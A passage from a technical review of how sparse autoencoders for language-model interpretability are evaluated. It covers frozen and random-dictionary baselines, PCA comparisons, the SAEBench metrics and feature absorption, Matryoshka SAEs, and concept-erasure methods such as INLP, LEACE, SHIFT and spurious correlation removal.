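- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate each latent.
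- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what each latent responds to are random and never change. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by at most 37 degrees.

The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on layer 12 activations from Gemma-2-2B over 500 million tokens of text. The table gives results for BatchTopK, a common SAE design that fixes the average number of active latents, here at 160 per token. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE's reconstruction captures. The editing score comes from RAVEL, a test of whether an edit can change one fact about an entity without changing others.

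| SAE | Explained variance | Automated interpretability | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | – | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The abstract says that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder. No single restricted SAE matches the trained SAE on all three, because the frozen decoder does much worse on editing and the soft-frozen decoder does worse on probing.

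The probing gaps are also larger than they look, because guessing scores 0.5. With one latent, the trained SAE scored 0.221 above chance, the frozen decoder 87% as much (0.192), and the frozen encoder 62% as much. On layer 19, with a different SAE design, the trained SAE scored 0.813 and the best frozen one 0.736, so freezing removed about a quarter of the advantage over guessing.

Which part of the SAE is frozen matters for probing and automated interpretability, because both use only the latents' values, which the encoder computes. Both matches that the abstract reports on these tests come from SAEs with a trained encoder and a frozen or restricted decoder. Training an encoder to work with random decoder directions constrains it somewhat but doesn't make it random. The SAE with a frozen encoder is the more direct control, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above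 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within 0.8 of a given true concept is below 1 in $10^{315}$, and conclude that the SAE must succeed through "vanishingly small adjustments". But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can be written as

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

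where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose $u$ freely. If it chooses a true concept's direction, $w$ has a similarity of 0.6 with that concept. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal about the concepts, and its good scores don't show that random directions are enough.

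Korznikov and colleagues chose this restriction because ordinary SAEs behaved similarly early in training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most of its directions were still near their random starting points. They also tried tighter limits. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.691, while the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. These two scores respond weakly to dictionary quality, which is a problem when they are used to compare SAEs.

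The editing results outside the main setting are hard to interpret. RAVEL's score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 (0 on the first measure and 1 on the second). On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.52. Trained and frozen SAEs score similarly there mainly because none of them edits much better than doing nothing.

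Statistical tests in the paper's appendix also weaken the claim that the controls "match" trained SAEs. In 30 comparisons per measure, trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on single-latent probing and 20 on editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded in its February 2026 abstract that SAEs "in their current state do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the later abstract listed by the machine learning conference ICML, it reports the same scores but concludes that "current evaluation metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features". The later conclusion fits the frozen-SAE results better. The case against SAEs themselves relies more on the paper's synthetic data,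 where the true features are known.

Tests of single latents may miss what training adds to SAEs if a concept is spread over a group of latents. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label and steer latents one at a time, so a dictionary whose latents worked only in groups would undermine those uses. They also report that when probes could use five latents, the best frozen SAE came within 3% to 8% of the trained one. These percentages are again based on full scores, which include the 0.5 expected from guessing. For BatchTopK on layer 12, the gap is 6% of the full score but 15% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance.

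*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) randomizes the dictionary more completely, using an SAE with random weights and an activation threshold set to give the same L0 as a trained SAE. Matching L0 matters because an SAE with more active latents has more chances to respond to a concept. Another control shuffles a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents, so each latent fires at the right time but writes the wrong direction. This can't change a probing score, which doesn't use the decoder, but it should ruin the score on any test that edits activations.

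Random dictionaries can also calibrate scores with no obvious zero. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* examines whether SAEs trained from different random seeds learn the same directions. Two large random dictionaries will have some similar directions by chance, so the paper reports similarity relative to this chance level. In experiments with limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between SAEs stayed within 1.5% of the chance level.

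### PCA as a baseline

Comparing an SAE with PCA tests whether the SAE's added complexity is necessary. PCA also gives the same result every time for the same activations. Karvonen and colleagues include it in SAEBench, fitted to 200 million activations. On Gemma-2-2B, PCA needs about 2,304 active components per token to reconstruct activations perfectly, while the SAEs in the frozen-decoder study had an L0 (average number of active latents per token) of 80 to 320. PCA's perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't show that it beats an SAE at equal sparsity.

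PCA can lose accuracy when it has to be sparse. Suppose every activation is either $(1, 0)$, for legal text, or $(0.6, 0.8)$, for medical text, and both occur equally often. An SAE can learn both directions and represent each activation exactly with one latent. PCA's directions must be at right angles. Without the usual mean subtraction, PCA finds $(0.894, 0.447)$, which lies halfway between the two concept directions, and $(0.447, -0.894)$. The first component is 0.894 on both kinds of text, so it doesn't distinguish them. The second is 0.447 on legal text and −0.447 on medical text. Exact reconstruction takes both components, and using only the first leaves a squared error of 0.2 on every activation.

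To match the sparsity of an SAE whose L0 is $k$, a researcher could keep only the $k$ principal components with the largest absolute values on each token. Because the components are orthogonal, this gives the smallest reconstruction error possible with $k$ of them. Keeping the same $k$ leading components for every token would be a weaker baseline, since an SAE can choose different latents for each token. For detection, limiting each probe to $k$ components or $k$ latents gives both methods the same number of inputs.

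PCA and SAEs differ in how many candidate features they offer a probe. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe can choose from at most 2,304 principal components, or from tens of thousands of SAE latents. With so many latents, some will track a concept by chance, which Korznikov and colleagues suggest is why their frozen SAEs do well at probing. An SAE may therefore beat PCA partly because its dictionary is larger. A frozen SAE with the same number of latents controls for dictionary size, and PCA controls for the learning method, so the two baselines work best together.

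The size difference may also affect the early comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, in which SAE latents had much higher automated interpretability scores than principal components in the first layers of a small model. PCA could produce at most 512 components there, far too few to give each common token its own. An SAE with thousands of latents can, and the results from random networks suggest that latents for single tokens are enough for a high score.

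## SAEBench and the scores it reports

Comparing SAEs with probes, prompts or principal components helps a researcher decide whether to use an SAE. SAE developers also have to choose between designs, and until 2025 most compared them by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to give developers a wider set of tests. They released a beta version in December 2024 and a revised one in March 2025, and published the work at ICML later that year.

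### One set of SAEs, one set of tests

When two teams publish scores for their own SAEs, the scores may differ because of the design, the training text, or the length of training. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out the last two by training more than 200 SAEs themselves, each on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. They used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and for each size and kind of SAE the team targeted six L0 values between 20 and 640.

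SAEBench evaluates seven kinds of SAE, most of which differ in how they keep latents at zero. The ReLU SAE uses a sparsity penalty. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number kept per token. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Gated and P-anneal SAEs also aim for better reconstruction at the same sparsity. The Matryoshka SAE instead changes what the SAE has to reconstruct.

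A single script runs all eight SAEBench tests. On a consumer graphics card, they take just under two hours for an SAE with 16,000 latents, plus about two and a half hours of setup that can be reused for many SAEs. The tests cover four capabilities, including disentanglement, which means keeping separate concepts in separate latents.

| Capability | Metric | What it measures | L0 that tends to score best |
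|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction | High |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability score | How well a written description predicts where a latent fires | Low |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How well one, two or five latents predict a labeled concept | Moderate |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How much specific latents take over from a general one | High |
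| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents rids a classifier of a bias | Moderate |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one concept's latents harms only that concept's probe | High |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact about an entity and no others | High |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes only dangerous biology knowledge | – |

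The last column is the reason for training SAEs at six levels of L0. If a new SAE with an L0 of 320 beats an old one with an L0 of 40 on TPP, the old design might have done just as well at 320. Matching L0 at a single level isn't enough either, because the designs can rank differently at other levels. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines, and checking whether the new design improves the whole curve. This also gives some protection against noise. If two designs were equally good and the noise at each level were independent, the new one would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning at all six levels.

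### Feature absorption

Most of the metrics measure general abilities, but one measures a specific flaw, absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described it in *A is for Absorption* after testing whether SAEs have latents for a word's first letter, a concept with an obvious right answer for every token. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It fired on most such tokens but not on "short", although a linear probe could detect the S there and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fired instead.

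Chanin and colleagues then checked whether latent 1085 also carried information about the letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the activation. Deleting it affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than deleting any other latent did. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before deleting the rest, which showed that the "short" latent had absorbed the more general "starts with S" concept.

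The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Let $s$ and $t$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ is the direction for everything else about "short", so that the activation on "short" is $s + t$. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents at a value of 1, which gives a penalty of $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient. If the second latent has the direction $(s + t)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, it can reconstruct the activation exactly on its own with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" latent that does not activate on "short".

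A small experiment supports this explanation. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still recovered the other two.

Absorption is hard to notice from a latent's strongest examples, because they can all fit its label even when the latent fails to activate on other text the label covers. A latent for deceptive text would be a poor safeguard if it had such gaps. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

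Their original measure counted a case only if the main latents were completely silent and one other latent had a far larger effect on the model's spelling than the rest. It also stopped working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the token where the model gives its answer. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the test of effects with a comparison of directions that works at any layer:

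1. Train a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations. Its direction $p$, scaled to length 1, stands in for the true concept.
2. Find the main latents for that letter. Start with the latent that predicts it best, and add another if it raises the F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, by more than 0.03. This allows for feature splitting, where a concept has several latents, such as one for capital L and one for lowercase l.
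3. On each test token that the probe classifies correctly, compute each latent's contribution along $p$, which is its value $a_i$ times $d_i \cdot p$, where $d_i$ is the latent's direction.
4. If the main latents contribute less than the activation itself has along $p$, and other latents make up some of the difference, compute the score below. Otherwise the score is zero.

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

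Among the latents other than the main one, only those with a positive contribution count. Suppose that on the token "short", the main latent contributes 2 along $p$ and the "short" latent contributes 6. The absorption score is then 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. The SAE's overall score is the average over all tokens the probe classified correctly. The charts show one minus this average, so higher is better.

The beta version counted another latent as absorbing only if its cosine similarity with the probe was at least 0.025 and it supplied at least 40% of the activation's component along $p$. The published paper turns both thresholds off. The score now includes absorption spread across many latents, which the team had seen in some SAEs, but it also includes overlap with the probe that is unrelated to absorption. If the main latent contributes 8 and twenty unrelated latents contribute 0.1 each, the score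 is 0.2 even though none of the twenty has absorbed the concept. Differences between SAEs at the same L0 are therefore more informative than the absolute score.

### The Matryoshka SAE

A "starts with S" latent can afford to stay silent on "short" only because a more specific latent covers for it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training so that the general latent can't count on this. They put the latents in a fixed order and treat the list as a set of nested dictionaries, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the smallest dictionary is the first 2,048 latents, the next is the first 6,144, and the largest is all 65,536. Each of the five dictionaries has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents:

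$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The full loss has an extra standard term. In the earlier example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the general latent "starts with S" but not the specific latent "short". The smallest dictionary's error on "short" is $\|s + t\|^2 = 2$ if the general latent does not fire and $\|t\|^2 = 1$ if it does. The general latent therefore learns to fire, and the specific latent only has to supply $t$. This incentive is absent for two latents that enter at the same step, since every dictionary contains either both or neither.

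At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE used one latent per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. However, it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. SAEBench trains each design on the same data, so its comparisons don't account for this extra compute.

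### What the scores showed

Karvonen and colleagues report that, in the usual range of L0 and with 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAE performed best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. In their post about the release, they call it best on four and "near best" on sparse probing. On SCR and absorption it led by 30% to 40%. But below an L0 of about 100, it came fifth of the seven kinds of SAE on reconstruction, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected it.

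These five metrics don't provide five independent confirmations. SCR and TPP both adapt the same earlier method, and Chanin, in his 2026 audit of the suite, advises against using either to evaluate SAEs. The comparison also wasn't neutral, because Karvonen and Neel Nanda are authors of both the benchmark and the Matryoshka paper. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial activations whose true features are known, provides some support. Matryoshka SAEs again reconstructed poorly but matched the true features best. But the artificial data suits them, because about two thirds of its features belong to hierarchies, the structure that Matryoshka training was designed for.

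Increasing the dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores for every kind of SAE, but absorption got worse, and SCR scores fell for most kinds. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, since a concept spread over more latents is harder to remove by deleting 20 of them. To test whether scores fell because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary, they varied the number deleted from 5 to 500, and scores still declined with size for most designs. Among the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, larger ones also did worse on absorption, SCR and TPP.

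Karvonen and colleagues call the Matryoshka SAE the only kind that improves on disentanglement with scale, but in their detailed results ReLU SAEs also improved on SCR between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, although they started from the lowest scores. On absorption, the Matryoshka SAE got slightly worse with size, though much less than the others did. All sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the largest SAEs may also have been the furthest from fully trained.

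Other results favour the older designs. ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 scored best on single-latent probing, and Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead at that sparsity. In Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think a model that small may represent professions and spelling too weakly for such tests to work. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for the Matryoshka advantage comes mostly from one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They add in the post that the advantage may shrink or vanish with smaller dictionaries.

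ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other kinds in the beta release of SAEBench, but the most in the later release, after the team improved how it trained them. Karvonen and colleagues believe the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents, which never fire and so can't absorb anything. Comparisons between designs therefore depend on training each one well, even when the benchmark trains them all itself.

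### Ranking SAEs against each other

Karvonen and colleagues kept the tasks on which other methods outperform SAEs, to cover a wide range of properties. This is a sensible choice for ranking SAEs. A task on which a linear probe scores 0.95 can still distinguish an SAE that scores 0.80 from one that scores 0.85. Dropping those tasks would also have made SAEs look better than they are.

An SAE that scores 0.85 can rank first among SAEs whether the probe scores 0.95 or 0.70, so its rank doesn't show whether it is a better choice than the probe. Some of the metrics also have a supervised method as their upper limit. The absorption score treats a linear probe as the correct answer, so an SAE can approach the probe but can't beat it. Chanin and colleagues compared the two directly on identifying first letters and found no Gemma Scope SAE with latents that matched the probe. A Matryoshka SAE's low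 absorption means that it has much less of a problem that other SAEs have and the probe does not.

SAEBench includes some comparisons with methods other than SAEs. Gemma Scope latents had clearly higher automated interpretability scores than neurons, principal components or single channels of the residual stream. On sparse probing, the SAEs' lead over PCA grew substantially as the number of latents rose from one to five. These results show that SAEs organize activations better than some other unsupervised methods, but none of the comparisons includes a dense probe.

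The rankings also depend on all the SAEs coming from the same model. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on the same model before training. The trained model's SAEs did better on most metrics, particularly sparse probing and SCR, but the untrained model's SAEs had higher TPP scores. TPP measures changes in a probe's accuracy, and probes on the untrained model started out less accurate (84% compared with 94% on the sparse probing tasks). The team warns that comparing TPP scores between models can therefore be misleading.

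### Why there is no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight metrics into one number. People use SAEs for different purposes, and the metrics differ in scale and noise, so any set of weights would be arbitrary. In Bussmann and colleagues' results, for example, the Matryoshka SAE was 0.02 worse than BatchTopK on variance explained and 0.44 better on absorption. Absorption would almost entirely decide which SAE ranked higher in a plain average, and variance explained would need more than 22 times the weight of absorption to reverse the ranking. That trade might suit someone who wants a reliable detector, but not someone who needs faithful reconstructions to trace a model's computation.

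SAEBench has no overall score, so authors can emphasize the metrics on which their SAE design performs best. Publishing all eight metrics across the full range of L0 would make that harder.

### How researchers have used and extended it

SAEBench accepts any SAE that can encode and decode activations, and the team has released its own SAEs and their scores for comparison. According to its documentation, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, SAEBench now also includes a second version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. The original version had 35 tasks drawn from five datasets. Chanin calls the suite the "de-facto standard" for evaluating SAEs.

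Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, used SAEBench to test a low-compute way to improve reconstruction. For the last 25 million tokens of training, he also penalized the SAE for changing the model's predictions. This removed 20% to 50% of the extra loss caused by running the model on reconstructions. The SAEBench results were mixed, though the reduction in loss would have been a clear success by the older standard. ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL, but their SCR scores fell noticeably.

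*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) goes beyond comparing designs and applies the metrics to models that learn from their own output. Comparing scores between versions of a model requires the same caution as the experiment with the untrained network. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity. The eight metrics don't measure this consistency. Each SAEBench score describes a single SAE, so an unstable design can still rank first.

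## Erasing a concept, removing a spurious correlation, changing one fact

Four of the eight SAEBench tests edit activations instead of only reading them. They measure whether an edit can remove a concept, a bias or a body of knowledge, or change a single fact. Removing a concept is a stronger test than detecting it, because a probe can detect a concept from one trace, but an edit must remove every trace. Suppose two of an activation's numbers are both +1 for text about women and −1 for text about men. A probe that reads only one of them is always right, but if a researcher deletes that number, a new probe can still read gender from the other.

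A removal also has to preserve other information. Setting the whole activation to zero would erase gender completely, but it would be useless because it would erase everything else too. Tests of removal therefore measure both how much of the concept remains and how much else the edit damaged. Karvonen and colleagues call the two goals completeness and isolation. They consider steering a weaker test of completeness than deletion, because steering a few important latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept spans many others.

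### Iterative nullspace projection

Researchers had methods for erasing concepts before they applied SAEs to language models, and SAE erasure should have to compete with them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. For a yes-or-no concept it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights $w$, to predict the concept from the activations.
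2. Remove each activation's component along $w$, so that the classifier gives every activation the same score:
$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word embeddings, vectors that each stand for one word. A linear classifier could at first tell male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy, but with only 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, which they expected because INLP only tries to block linear classifiers.

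INLP needs many rounds partly because the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the direction along which the concept changes the activation. In the earlier steering example, with concept $s$, background $n$ and activation $(s + n,\; n)$, the best probe had weights $(1, -1)$. Removing that direction leaves $(n + s/2,\; n + s/2)$, which still contains the concept. A second round has to remove the only remaining direction, which also removes the background.

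Removing the difference-in-means direction, $(1, 0)$, would have left $(0, n)$ after one step. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared this kind of single projection with 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings. The single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the rest of the space less. For example, randomly chosen words kept more of their nearest neighbours.

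### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) calls a concept linearly guarded when no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, and proves that this holds if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. A linear classifier's average score on a class depends only on that class's average activation. With a convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, replacing the scores within a class with their average never increases the average loss. So if every class has the same average activation, a constant guess does at least as well as any linear classifier.

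Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation. The whitening matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation.

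For a yes-or-no concept the formula has a simpler form, provided the activations' covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has an inverse:

$$r(x) = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\, \delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The vector $\delta$ is the difference in means, and $w$ is the direction that a least-squares probe would use. LEACE therefore uses a probe to estimate the amount of the concept, then subtracts that amount along the difference in means. In the toy example, if half the activations have the concept, the result is $(n + 0.5,\; n)$, which removes the concept and keeps the background in both numbers.

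Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the activations of BERT, an older language model, for short biographies labeled with gender and profession. After the edit, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while a profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The classifier recognized the correct profession at different rates for men and women, and the typical gap between these rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

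One likely reason is that LEACE equalizes the average activations of men and women over the whole dataset, not within each profession. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 for female nurses and male professors, and −1 for male nurses and female professors. If the four groups are the same size, men and women both average zero, so the condition holds, but among nurses alone that number still reveals gender perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed this problem and trained each round of INLP on a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) formally separates the two guarantees. It also describes SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE that preserves the covariance between the activations and the main task's labels.

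*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also warns that ranking texts by a score can still separate two groups whose average scores are equal. This matters for anyone who scores erasure by AUC, the measure used in most of the probing studies. If a direction gives every text about men a score of 0, and gives texts about women a score of 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%, both averages are zero, but ranking the texts by that score gives an AUC of 0.9.

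The choice of erasure method can also change conclusions about how a model works. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from one BERT layer at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted missing words. INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the information, while LEACE removed 17. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. If LEACE is more accurate, someone using only INLP would have focused on the wrong part of the model.

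A random control, which erased the same number of randomly chosen dimensions at every layer, left the loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model at 0.69 bits per byte of text. Erasing part of speech with LEACE raised the loss to 1.73. SAL, a related method that doesn't adjust for correlations between the activation's dimensions, raised it to 3.24. The control shows that the loss depends on which dimensions are erased, and the gap between LEACE and SAL shows how much more a cruder method can raise it.

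### SHIFT: deleting gender latents by hand

LEACE needs labels for the concept it erases, and those labels must not coincide with the labels for the main task. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession have identical labels in this data, so LEACE fitted to it would erase both.

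Their method, SHIFT, relies on a person's judgment instead:

1. Estimate how much deleting each SAE latent would change the classifier's loss, and keep the latents with large effects. This gave 67 latents, from SAEs at many places in the model.
2. Read the text on which each latent is most active, along with the tokens that it promotes.
3. Delete the latents that seem irrelevant to the task. Marks and colleagues deleted 55, including some that promote female-associated language.
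4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. If the classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender about half the time. The worst group is whichever of the four had the lowest accuracy on profession.

| Method | Labels used beyond the biased set | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
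|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | None | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | None | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | None | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neuron skyline | Gender | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Feature skyline | Gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | Profession | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

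Concept bottleneck probing trains a classifier only on how closely an activation matches each concept in a list. The two skylines delete the 55 latents or neurons that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced data. SHIFT did as well as the feature skyline without the gender labels, and better on the worst group, so the feature skyline is evidently not an upper limit. It selects latents only by their effect on predicting gender, so it may delete some that also help identify professions.

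SHIFT's results are impressive, and after retraining, the classifier almost matched one trained on balanced data. The comparison with neurons is weaker than it looks, because it is limited to 55 neurons. In a separate test on grammar, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the model's performance, so 55 may be too few to hold most of the information about gender. The neuron skyline does show that the SAEs represented gender with fewer units. People could also interpret those units, whereas Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because almost none were interpretable.

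Marks and colleagues didn't compare SHIFT with INLP or LEACE because, they said, those methods need data in which gender and profession aren't correlated. That is reasonable for a researcher who has only the biased biographies and doesn't know what is wrong with them. But a researcher who suspected gender could label it in other text and fit LEACE there, or delete words such as "she" from the biographies. SHIFT should be most valuable when nobody suspects the unwanted signal. This experiment doesn't quite test that, because Marks and colleagues had built the dataset around gender and judged the latents themselves.

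Other researchers have since reused the task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general SAEs with ones specialized for a narrower kind of text and reported that this improved SHIFT. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which finds the relevant latents with less computation and needs fewer of them than SHIFT. The paper compares CircuitLasso with SHIFT, concept bottleneck probing and a linear probe on the SAE's latents, but not with a dedicated erasure method.

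### Spurious correlation removal (SCR)

SHIFT takes too much human work to run on hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned it into an automatic score, which became SCR in SAEBench:

1. Train a linear classifier on a fully biased set, for example male professors and female nurses.
2. Train another probe to predict gender, with weights $p$.
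3. Give each latent an attribution score, $(d \cdot p)(\bar{a}_{\text{women}} - \bar{a}_{\text{men}})$, where $d$ is the latent's direction and $\bar{a}$ is its average value on each group.
4. Set the latents with the largest scores, positive or negative, to zero. SAEBench's main results delete 20.
5. Test the biased classifier on a balanced set.

Suppose a latent's direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the gender probe, and the latent averages 3.0 on women's biographies and 0.2 on men's. Its attribution score is 0.5 × (3.0 − 0.2) = 1.4. A latent for commas with the same dot product but averages of 6.0 and 5.9 scores 0.05, so SCR does not change it.

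The final score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieved:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy at predicting the profession, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the deletion, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the profession. If $A_{\text{base}}$ is 0.60, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is 0.80 and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is 0.95, then SCR is 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57. If the deletion also destroyed information about professions and accuracy fell to 0.55, SCR would be −0.05/0.35, or about −0.14. SCR therefore depends on both completeness and isolation, and a low score can come from a failure of either.

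SAEBench averages over four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories. For the products, the spurious signal is whether the review is positive. After deleting the latents, SAEBench adds back the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. Any gender information in that part remains and lowers the score, as it should if the SAE has missed some of the concept.

In the 2024 version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could replace the person in judging whether each latent related to gender or to the profession. It agreed moderately with human labels, scoring 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for professions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. SAEBench leaves the judge out to save money and avoid its biases. Scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81.

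SCR automates SHIFT, but it also loses SHIFT's main advantage over LEACE, which was that it needed no gender labels. SCR uses those labels to train the probe that selects latents. A researcher who has them could fit LEACE too, so LEACE would be a fair baseline for SCR. Karvonen and colleagues designed SCR to compare SAEs, and they state in the 2024 paper that they were not trying to improve on the best erasure methods. Without the LEACE baseline, a reader who sees an SCR of 0.57 can't tell whether LEACE would have scored 0.50 or 0.95 on the same classifier.

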